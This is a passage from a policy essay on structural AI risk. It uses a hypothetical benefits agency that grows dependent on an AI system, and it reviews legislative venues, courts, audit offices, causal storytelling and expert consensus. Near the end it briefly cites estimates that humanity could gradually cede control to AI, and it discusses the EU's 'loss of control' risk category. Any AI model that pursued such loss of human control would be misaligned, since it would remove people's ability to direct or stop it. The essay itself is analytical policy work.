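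The White House then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation could override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

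None of these measures was a statute, but they may still have had an effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that mainly requires notice, before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so federal pressure was perhaps only part of the reason for the change.

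On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use and deployment. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. A narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

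Senators were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

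The election changed the proposed terms of federal preemption more than it changed whether a bill has the votes to pass. Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, with 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to The Irish Times' *Chuck Schumer defeats Chris Van Hollen to keep US Senate Democratic leadership* (2026). On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) shows that the industry still wants a single set of rules. Under the Senate's usual rules, ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, points out that a bill must also survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which in a full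 Senate means 67 votes, including at least eleven Republicans.

The dispute affects the casework finding less than it affects laws about AI developers. The June draft leaves rules on the use of AI to the states, and the FRONTIER Act protects state procurement and state rules for organisations that deploy AI. An American state could probably require a staff test in its own benefits office under either text, though courts would decide what counts as "development".

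However, neither bill is likely to help such an office. The June draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and staff losing the ability to decide claims would not meet that definition.

### What committees decide before anyone votes

Which committee handles a subject largely determines what its members think the subject is about. For much of the twentieth century, for example, Congress dealt with tobacco mainly through agriculture committees, which were concerned with growers, harvests and prices. After the surgeon general's 1964 report linked smoking with illness, health committees began to claim the subject, and in the mid-1970s their hearings came to outnumber those of the agriculture committees, according to Cairney. Health committees had reason to call doctors and ask about deaths, and they could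 do so without proving that the earlier testimony about jobs was false.

Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed several issues through congressional hearings. They found that particular committees were biased on particular issues, but that new committees often claimed an issue as people redefined it. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, note that strict rules decide which committee considers a bill, while committees have more freedom over nonlegislative hearings. A coalition can therefore ask a friendly committee for a hearing even if that committee has no power to write the law.

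Senate Democrats are debating which committee should handle AI. In a letter of 19 November released by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), John Hickenlooper suggested a Select Committee on AI to work alongside the existing committees and keep a "constant spotlight" on the technology. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes a wider debate among Democrats about how to set rules quickly. Chris Van Hollen, who was running for majority leader, responded with a different plan. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reports that it combined a bipartisan joint committee with stronger oversight by existing committees. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reports that Schumer won on 1 December, but his victory did not settle which committee would handle AI.

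A specialist committee on AI could build up knowledge and keep working after press coverage fades, but it could also become as close to AI companies as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was to the nuclear industry. That committee handled nearly all nuclear legislation from 1946 to 1977 and was among the industry's strongest supporters for most of that time. Members of an AI committee would also probably spend their time on the most capable models. In his letter, Hickenlooper mentions jobs, energy bills, concentrated wealth and catastrophic accidents, but not the risk that public offices could lose the ability to work without AI.

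In the agency's parliament, a welfare committee would ask how many claimants were wrongly refused, and a science committee would ask how accurate the system is. The managers have good answers to both questions. A public accounts committee would be more likely to ask what the government would do if the supplier doubled its price, which the managers can't answer.

### Regulators, buyers and auditors

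Some sector regulators already deal with dependence that builds slowly. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to prepare exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical functions. A bank supervisor can ask to see these plans before anything fails. No comparable supervisor oversees the benefits agency, because governments usually write such rules for companies rather than for their own offices.

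A data protection regulator might have some authority. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, and in many cases gives people a right to human intervention. Any claimant can complain without a lawyer. But the regulator would examine how the agency handles personal data and individual decisions, and it might be satisfied if an employee with little training clicked "approve" after a glance at the file. It would have to check whether the employee could have decided differently.

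Procurement officials have more direct influence over the cause. They can require the supplier to export case data in a usable format, help a successor take over, and leave a sample of claims for staff to decide without the system. They can act without a new law, but mostly when a contract begins or comes up for renewal. The ministry and the agency also run procurement, and both belong to the dominant coalition.

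An audit office is more independent. Britain's National Audit Office, for example, examines whether departments spend money economically, efficiently and effectively, and it has legal access to their documents. It may not question the merits of a policy's objectives. The casework finding fits within that limit because it concerns whether the agency can deliver the benefits system's aims if the supplier withdraws, not whether those aims are right. Auditors also like numbers, so they would quickly understand a staff test. However, they can only recommend changes, not order them.

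### Does "systemic risk" cover slow dependence?

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which other companies use to build their products. The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the models.

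Parts of this definition fit slow dependence quite well. If hundreds of European agencies relied on one model and dismissed the people who could do the work, the harm would reach society as a whole and would have spread along the chain. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. An agency can lose its caseworkers to fairly simple software, and the staff cuts are the finance ministry's decision. The code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 also directs developers to other concerns, listing four systemic risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control there means that people can no longer direct or shut down a model, so it does not cover an office that has no experts left.

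The AI Office could read the definition broadly, especially for a model that many governments use, but a coalition should not rely on that. The coalition would also struggle to get the office to consider its concerns. The Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the office about the model's developer, and it lets a scientific panel send the office alerts, but it gives benefit claimants no similar right to approach the office.

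Another part of the Act suits the finding better. It classifies AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and it requires them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. National regulators enforce most of these duties, and anyone who suspects a breach may complain to them. The main drawback is delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the first high-risk duties to December 2027. A regulator would also have to accept that competent oversight includes being able to decide a claim without the system, which the Act does not state explicitly.

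### Suing over a harm that everyone shares

American federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court set out three requirements for standing: the person must have a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. Many people can meet these requirements at once. If a factory poisoned a million people, each of them could sue. But courts turn away injuries that are both widely shared and abstract, such as living under a government that has become less accountable, because they consider those a matter for elections.

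Someone who may need disability support in eight years would fail at the first step. Causation would also be hard to prove, because the managers, the finance ministry and the supplier each contributed, and the caseworkers left for ordinary reasons. Even a claimant who was wrongly refused support might win only a corrected payment, which would end the case without changing the agency.

Climate cases show how much a lawsuit's outcome depends on the legal route. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue because it was losing coastline and a statute gave it a right to challenge the federal environmental agency. The state won five to four. In *Juliana v. United States*, young people asked for a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020, an appeals court accepted that some of them had concrete injuries, but dismissed the case two to one because it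 thought courts lacked the power to order such a plan.

European courts have been more willing to hear cases brought by associations. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the Urgenda foundation, requiring the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in a case brought by an association of older women and four of its members. The court rejected the four women's individual claims because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it allowed the association to act for its members. When a harm is spread over many people, an organisation may therefore find it easier to bring a case than any one victim would.

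The field-burning dispute in Idaho is smaller but closer to what a new coalition might attempt. A group called Safe Air for Everyone first argued in 2002 that burning crop residue counted as disposing of hazardous waste. The judge dismissed the suit because the residue was part of the growing process and so was not waste. Ley and Weber report that the group still gained a public record of the harm, expert witnesses and new contacts among environmental lawyers. While working on the appeal, those lawyers noticed that Idaho's clean-air plan did not list field burning as a permitted source of pollution. The group then challenged a federal agency's decision to approve a change to the plan, and won. The smoke was equally diffuse in both suits, but the second succeeded because it identified a particular agency decision that broke a specific rule.

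A Dutch court applied similar reasoning to welfare software in 2020. Campaign groups challenged SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag people for possible benefit fraud, and the court struck down the legislation behind it partly because people could not adequately check how the system worked. The casework coalition should look for a comparable duty, such as a rule that an official must reconsider a refusal on request. If nobody at the agency can reconsider a refusal, one ordinary claimant could bring the whole problem to court.

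American state officials have chosen cases with identifiable victims. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI defends its protections for young users. The suits are far from a judgment, but they involve a specific product and company, public statements about safety and people who came to harm. Attorneys general can also often enforce consumer law without proving an injury of their own. The casework finding involves no misleading advertisement or bereaved family, and the likely defendant is the government.

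### What local bodies can do

Councils are easy to approach and can act quickly, as the local votes against data centres showed. In Spokane County, Washington, campaigners filled the meetings of the local air pollution board, and in 1995 the board voted 3–2 to phase out field burning over seven years. The state's Department of Ecology supported the decision and ended bluegrass burning in 1998. Canadian towns similarly helped restrict lawn pesticides. However, Pralle (2006) warns in *The "Mouse That Roared"* that moving an issue to a new venue can backfire.

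A council has no authority over a national benefits agency, but if it pays some housing support itself, it could run the staff test in its own office. The costs and results from a few hundred claims would be more useful to the coalition than a council motion criticising the national agency.

### Opponents shop for venues too

The farmers in the field-burning dispute were at least as skilled at venue shopping as the campaigners. In 1999 Idaho's legislature gave control of field burning to the state's agriculture department, whose job was to promote farming. When Safe Air for Everyone warned officials it was ready to sue over the clean-air plan, the farmers' allies had the legislature amend the plan before the case could start. In Washington, farmers held talks with health groups while secretly persuading legislators to weaken the county's air pollution board.

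That last move angered residents, who formed the group that later won the board's vote. When the farmers asked the Department of Ecology to overturn the phase-out, they met officials who had taken part in the talks and thought the farmers had acted in bad faith. If a coalition wins by a trick in one venue, people in the next may remember it. Ley and Weber's account may make persistence look more reliable than it is, because they studied only two disputes and the campaigners eventually won both.

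The campaign for preemption is venue shopping on a larger scale, since companies that face strict laws in several states would rather deal with one legislature. The benefits agency's supplier and managers have options too. The supplier could call its records trade secrets and make the coalition spend a year arguing about access. Managers could hire consultants to confirm that the system is accurate, even though nobody disputes its accuracy. The finance ministry could announce an internal review that reports after the contract has been renewed. If a court ruled against the agency, ministers with a majority could change the law.

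Safe Air for Everyone's experience suggests that the coalition should give little warning. Before publishing anything, it should secure the auditor's interest and prepare its baseline figures and contract wording. Some courts expect a formal letter before a claim, which gives the other side time to react. This is another reason not to start in court.

### Ranking the venues for the casework finding

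The table scores seven venues from 0 (fails the test) to 3 (passes it well). The scores are judgements about the hypothetical agency, and a lawyer or former auditor who knew the country would change some of them. The AI Office row applies only if the country is in the EU.

| Venue | Authority over cause | Who may bring it | Evidence | Speed | Remedy | Safety from reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
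| Audit office | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Procurement office | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Parliament | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Data protection regulator | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Local council | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Courts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

A venue that scores zero for authority cannot be the main decision-maker, whatever its total score. The council is still useful for a trial, but the AI Office is not worth the coalition's limited time.

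The first three totals are too close to settle the order. If remedy counted double, procurement and Parliament would lead with 14 points each and the audit office would have 13. The audit office should still come first because its report would improve the coalition's chances with the other two. Ministry officials can ignore a researcher's estimate of how many staff could decide a claim, but they would find it awkward to renew a contract a few months after the state's own auditor had published the figure. The procurement office can then write the annual test into the new contract. Once there are results to show, the coalition should go to Parliament for a law that would protect the test from the next round of budget cuts.

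Charities can file a data protection complaint at the same time, since it costs little and may produce documents. A court case should wait until there is a claimant whose refusal was clearly wrong and who was entitled by a rule to a competent review.

Timing could change this order. If the agency renewed its contract for seven years last month, procurement would fall to the bottom and Parliament would move up. If a claimant's appeal is already before a senior court, the coalition should offer evidence now, or the judges will decide without it.

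## Explaining the cause of a harm that has no villain

The auditor, the procurement office and Parliament will all want to know who or what made the agency so dependent on its system. The accurate answer is that many people did, each for a decent reason. That answer gives an official nobody to question and nothing obvious to change.

The political scientist Deborah Stone described this difficulty in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). People tolerate a lot of hardship while they see it as fate. It becomes a political problem once someone persuades them that human action caused it, because human action could then stop it. Such a causal story combines a factual claim that one group's conduct harms another with a moral claim that someone is responsible.

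The cause people accept also narrows the remedies they consider. American safety campaigns long blamed road deaths on careless drivers, which suggested better driving lessons as the remedy. In 1965, Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed how manufacturers designed cars. Drivers were presumably as careless as before, but a year later Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards for vehicles.

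### Stone's four kinds of cause

Stone sorted causes by whether somebody guided the action and whether somebody intended the result. *Individual Interpretation Matters* (Adams, 2012) summarises the four combinations roughly as follows.

| | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: a machine works as designed and does harm, or an official follows a routine without thinking | Accidental cause: a storm or an earthquake |
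| Purposeful action | Intentional cause: oppression, or a conspiracy that works | Inadvertent cause: carelessness, or a side effect nobody foresaw |

A mechanical cause is one where somebody wanted the result but left the action to machines, other people or automatic procedures. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives companies that put profit before pollution control as an example of an intentional cause.

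The strongest accusation is that a harm was intentional, because this blames someone who knew what would happen. Calling it an accident is the strongest defence, since nobody is then to blame. Stone considered the other two kinds of cause weaker positions in a political dispute, so each side tries to present the problem as intentional or accidental instead.

Structural AI risk mostly has inadvertent causes. The agency's managers chose to buy the system, but they did not mean to lose the ability to decide a claim. Part of the case is mechanical, because the finance ministry wanted lower spending and cut the staff budget after every saving without checking which skills would be lost. The managers might prefer an accidental explanation, that experienced caseworkers simply reached retirement age.

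However, no single decision did the damage, and Stone treated causes of that sort separately. She described harms that come from unforeseeable interactions in a complicated system, from the ingrained habits of large organisations, or from social patterns that perpetuate themselves. She thought such explanations were of little use in politics because they offer no single point of control, no one who could plausibly take responsibility and no place to intervene. In practice, they work much like calling the harm an accident, so a manager at the benefits agency could cite the theory of structural risk in self-defence.

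The researcher has some choice about where to look for a cause. Mark Bovens, who writes about how analysts explain policy failures, points out that several large bureaucracies usually share the important parts of a policy decision. Observers can therefore explain the same events differently by picking out different agents and arranging them in different causal chains. Several of these explanations may be accurate at once, although some will be false.

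### What experiments show about heroes, villains and victims

Researchers can use the narrative policy framework, which Michael Jones and Mark McBeth set out in 2010, to turn claims about political stories into testable hypotheses. Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett (2020) list its four parts: a setting, characters (victims, villains and heroes), a plot that connects motives and events, and a moral, which is usually the policy the storyteller wants. In the casework example, the setting is an automated benefits office and the victims are claimants. The plot is a series of savings that each led to a staff cut, and the moral is the annual staff test. Retired caseworkers could be the heroes, but there is no obvious villain.

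Adams tested whether the kind of cause a story gives affects readers' opinions, using a dispute over returning wild bison to public grassland in eastern Montana. About 780 university students read either a neutral text or one of four stories, which argued for or against the bison's return and gave either an intentional or an inadvertent cause. They answered six questions about the policy before and after reading. Adams divided the readers of each kind of story into six groups, by the story's position and the readers' earlier views. The intentional stories significantly moved opinion in five of the six groups, and the inadvertent ones in two.

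Calculated from Adams's test statistics and group sizes, the largest of these shifts was about 0.46 standard deviations of the change in opinion, among bison supporters who read an intentional story against the bison. The largest for an inadvertent story was about 0.24. Adams used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach. With two-tailed tests, three of the five significant results for intentional stories would still be significant, but neither of the two for inadvertent stories would be. The reported tests also don't compare the two kinds of story directly, so some of the apparent advantage of blaming someone could be due to chance.

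Results from other experiments differ on which character matters. In *Cultural Characters and Climate Change* (Jones 2013), a sample chosen to resemble the American population read one of four texts on climate change. Respondents who liked the heroes more thought the risk was greater and gave more support to the story's policy. *Fracking Bad Guys* reports a similar experiment on hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. All 1,145 participants received the same facts, and three of the four groups also read a story. The stories significantly changed participants' feelings only about the villains. The stories had no direct effect on policy preferences, though the analysis suggests an indirect effect through dislike of the villains.

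Both studies randomly assigned the stories but could not do the same for people's feelings about the characters. People who already wanted climate policy may have liked the heroes for that reason, so the evidence that characters influence policy views is weaker than the evidence that stories change how people see characters.

A story about success had one of the larger effects. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people on the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. Information about the law produced a 0.07 standard deviation increase in the belief that government responds to citizens, while a short fictional film about campaigners whose work preceded the law produced a 0.5 standard deviation increase. The film also increased searches for information about climate marches by 54% and donations to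 lobbying organisations by 19%, whereas the information alone had no effect on advocacy. The benefits coalition could tell a similar story if one office rebuilt a small team of caseworkers and the team caught a mistake.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Legislators are a harder audience to study because they are few and busy. For *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email 7,355 American state legislative offices. The email had six versions. Each contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial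 recognition software.

The experiment counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. According to the journal article on the experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the background email. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did states with less experience of AI policy.

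These are relative increases. If 10% of offices had responded to the background email, 13.4% would have responded to a story and 12.8% to expert information. At those rates, an experiment would need about 50,000 offices for each message to reliably detect the difference between stories and expert information, and the country has fewer than 7,400. The result therefore supports using stories, but not using them in place of facts.

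The experiment also measured clicks, and a legislator may click on a story out of curiosity and then vote against the bill. It took place before ChatGPT made AI familiar. More importantly for the casework finding, neither story resembled a harm produced by many reasonable decisions, because the Williams story had an identifiable victim and police force and the China story had a rival.

Who tells the story may matter too. Brennen (2025), *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, describes five randomised trials by Pennsylvania State University. Each sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use to federal and state policymakers with a record of interest in the subject. In the first two trials, policymakers clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. In later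 trials, they opened, answered and clicked on emails less often when the story was about somebody else.

The studies used different comparison groups, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the success of the Williams story. The Pennsylvania team compared stories with emails that already offered useful information, while Schiff and Schiff compared them with a description of a think tank. Someone else's story may work better than an email with little useful information, but no better than a good fact sheet. The coalition's safest course is to have a claimant or a retired caseworker write in their own name and attach the figures.

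Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. The coalition should therefore measure support for the staff test as well as clicks.

In a newer test that concerned AI risk directly, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. People worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and the catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This finding favours opening with the claimant who cannot get a decision reconsidered this year, and covering the wider loss of human influence later.

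### Four honest versions of the casework finding

An explanation of a harm that has no villain can still point to a custodian who neglected a duty, an official who ignored a warning, a rule that pushed good people into bad choices, or one victim of a wider pattern. The table shows the casework finding in each form. Ruth, the claimant, and the agency are both hypothetical.

| Version | The finding in that form | Remedy it implies |
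|---|---|---|
| Negligent custodian | The agency's board must keep benefits running. It checked costs and errors every year, but in ten years it never counted the employees who could decide a claim without the system. | A legal duty to count and test trained staff every year, and a minimum number |
| Duty-holder who was warned | In March the chief executive received a report that nobody at the agency could decide a disputed claim from the file. In September the agency began renewing the supplier's contract on the same terms. | A deadline for a public reply, with reasons for any refusal to act |
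| Rule that forces bad choices | Whenever the agency saved money, the finance ministry cut its staff budget by the same amount. A manager who kept caseworkers in reserve would have missed the savings target. | A budget rule that lets the agency spend part of each saving on trained staff |
| Named victim | Ruth lost her housing support and asked for a person to reconsider. She received an explanation from the system that had refused her, and nobody at the agency could check it. | A competent human review for Ruth and everyone in her position |

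Telling the first version is honest only if the board really had that duty and could reasonably have seen the problem. Board minutes and the agency's founding law would help to settle this. The accusation must also be that the board failed to look at the whole, because each manager's decision made sense at the time. Voters who hear this story may conclude that officials who neglected a public service should not get more money, which the remedy requires.

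The second version isn't true yet, since the researcher has only just reported the problem. It could become true if the agency received a dated report, had fair time to respond and did nothing. In Adams's account of Stone, intentional causes include actions taken with full knowledge of their consequences, so a clear warning can move later conduct out of the inadvertent category without anyone inventing a motive. The coalition should send the warning only once its baseline figures are ready, and it must describe the chief executive's conduct before the warning as a mistake.

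The rule version is the most accurate of the four. It explains why competent people kept making the same choice, and it names the finance ministry as a body that could change the incentive. Its weakness is that budget rules are dull. A former manager who tried to keep ten caseworkers and lost the argument would make the rule easier to understand, if such a person exists.

Ruth's case is the easiest to remember, but a corrected payment could end it, just as it could end a lawsuit. In Shanto Iyengar's experiments on television news, published in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), viewers who saw reports about an individual poor person were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their situation than viewers who saw reports about poverty in general. For both reasons, Ruth's story needs the staff figures beside it.

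The coalition should also not choose a claimant just because the refusal was outrageous. The system may make fewer mistakes than caseworkers did, and a shocking error would suggest that it makes more. Ruth's complaint holds even if the refusal was correct, because nobody at the agency could tell whether it was.

### Would a villain lead to the wrong remedy?

Many people who campaign on AI already have a villain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the apparent inevitability of AI is a story that protects corporate control of the technology. As evidence of bad faith, it notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. AI Populists would find this account familiar. The institute also describes the opposing account, in which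 regulation is needless bureaucracy that blocks innovation and lets China win.

Companies do lobby, and the AI Now Institute's account may be right about national legislation, but applying it to the benefits agency would mean blaming the supplier. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk is whether better conduct by one party would have prevented most of the harm. A more scrupulous supplier might have made the case data easier to export, but the agency would still have stopped training caseworkers. Even if Parliament fined the supplier or replaced it with a smaller company, nobody at the agency would be able to decide a claim a year later.

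The opposing story, in which "bureaucracy" is the villain, would also fail at the agency. Its natural remedy is to remove more staff and checks, which would make the agency even more dependent.

Naming a villain can also make useful remedies look foolish. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* traces American policy after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. China published a national AI strategy soon afterwards. The strategy did not mention the United States, but American commentators and officials came to describe a new Cold War. Boine argues that export controls and investment restrictions then seemed natural, while cooperation on AI safety seemed naive. This is one interpretation of the history, and the United States had other reasons to worry about its supply of computer chips. At the agency, too, a coalition that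 calls the managers crooks will find it harder to obtain their records or their help with the staff test.

People who defend naming a villain can reply that an accurate story is no use if nobody acts. Stone's argument supports this reply, and Adams's experiment supports it weakly. Yet some influential stories about AI have no obvious human villain. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain changed its approach to AI governance in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed AI* summarises a study which found that heroes and beneficiaries supported the main narratives, and that the structure of these narratives changed little even after ChatGPT launched. Neither study shows how a villain would have changed the outcome.

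The AI Now Institute complains that concern about threats to humanity led mostly to voluntary measures, often designed with the companies themselves. If that is right, the story prompted governments to act but gave no one a duty, which left industry to shape the response. Those who say a story needs a villain are therefore right that it needs someone responsible, but that person need not be guilty. Adams notes that, in Stone's account, causal stories also give particular people the authority to fix a problem. The finance ministry can have that role because it controls the budget rule, even if no official there did anything wrong.

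The coalition should lead with the rule and the staff figures when it addresses the auditor and the finance ministry. With newspapers and individual legislators, it should let a claimant like Ruth speak first and then explain the rule. It should accuse someone of ignoring a warning only after that person has ignored one.

The coalition could test this advice before relying on it, but a national parliament has too few members. If 10% of recipients normally responded, the test would need about 1,400 people for each version to detect an increase as large as the one stories produced in the legislators' experiment. Four versions and a comparison email would need about 7,000 recipients. A large country has enough local councillors, and the emails could ask them whether they would support a staff test in their own council's benefits office.

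## Building agreement among experts who can advise governments

The staff figures will persuade an auditor only if other specialists accept that the test measures something real. If an economist calls the test sound and a computer scientist calls it meaningless, the minister can follow whichever advice is more convenient.

Haas (1992), introducing a journal issue on expert advice in international politics, lists four things that members of an epistemic community share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem and which policies would change it, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a policy aim. Members need recognised expertise, but they can come from different disciplines and need not be scientists.

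In the benefits case, such experts might value a claimant's right to a competent decision and believe that people lose skills they stop using. They might accept the results of tests on real case files and want every public agency to keep some staff who can do its work.

Members of an interest group can also share values and a policy aim. Haas expects experts to withdraw from the policy debate if their causal beliefs prove wrong, but expects an interest group to carry on. In the dispute over whaling, Haas classes whale biologists as experts of this kind, and the whaling industry's managers and environmental lobbyists as interest groups.

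### When governments ask for advice

Governments turn to experts mainly when they are uncertain. A minister who doesn't understand a problem may not know which policy would serve their own interests. Officials often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis disrupts their routines, though experts can also cause that disruption by publishing a result that reaches the news. Experts' influence lasts longest if members of their network hold posts in ministries and international bodies, where they can narrow the options that politicians choose from.

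Political scientists disagree about how leaders use expert advice after a shock. Some expect leaders to defer to anyone who offers credible technical advice. Others expect them to accept only advice that serves their existing aims, or to use experts to justify waiting and to spread the blame. Haas acknowledges that earlier studies of American science policy found scientists had only slight and temporary influence.

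The benefits agency's managers are not uncertain, because their error figures look good. Elsewhere, automated welfare decisions have caused shocks. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Australia had to cancel 400,000 welfare debts that its "Robodebt" scheme had wrongly issued, and how a Dutch algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by mistakenly demanding repayment of child benefits. The Dutch government resigned. But both scandals were about wrong decisions, so an accurate system may never cause a similar scandal. Experts who take up the casework finding will probably have to create the uncertainty themselves by asking how many of the agency's employees can decide a claim alone, a number the agency does not have.

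### Why agreement achieved more on ozone than on climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but governments could not agree on international cuts. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to little more than research. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out.

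Haas's own study of the ozone negotiations, in the same journal issue, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with identifying the threat and helping to choose the remedy. Some worked inside the American government and the United Nations Environment Programme, so they could give advice without waiting to be asked. By influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, they changed what other governments and companies could expect to gain from resisting an agreement.

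DuPont had resisted further controls on CFCs for years. Less than two weeks after an international scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere in March 1988, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that the evidence influenced its decision, though the prospect of profit from selling substitutes surely did too. It was also easier to regulate a few large producers than thousands of small ones.

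Climate scientists built a much larger organisation, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 1988 it has assembled thousands of researchers to assess the evidence, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Few expert networks have agreed so firmly on the cause of a problem. Yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than in 1990. Still, the IPCC's reports informed the 1992 climate convention, the 2015 Paris Agreement and many national laws, and emissions would probably have been higher without them.

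Climate scientists shared tests of validity at least as good as those of the ozone scientists, but they agreed much less on a policy aim, since knowing that carbon dioxide warms the planet does not settle how fast each country should cut its emissions or who should pay. CFCs were one family of chemicals, and replacements were being developed, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy and their producers include states. In John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, as Haas summarises it, experts could likewise agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl".

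Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference was due to cost and how much to the experts. Experts also agree more easily on a remedy when it is cheap. Both explanations give the benefits coalition reason to ask experts to endorse something small and affordable, such as the staff test, before the parties have taken sides on it.

### Do researchers on structural AI risk agree?

Researchers on structural AI risk mostly meet Haas's test of shared values, because they want people to keep real influence over the institutions that govern them. Many also believe that competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI, but they disagree about how far this would go. Kulveit and colleagues cite Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI with general human-level abilities and dies out as a result. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*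 expresses doubt that all humans would lose power to aligned AI. Critch's estimate does not assume aligned AI, so the two claims concern different events, and it is unclear exactly how much Critch and the critic disagree.

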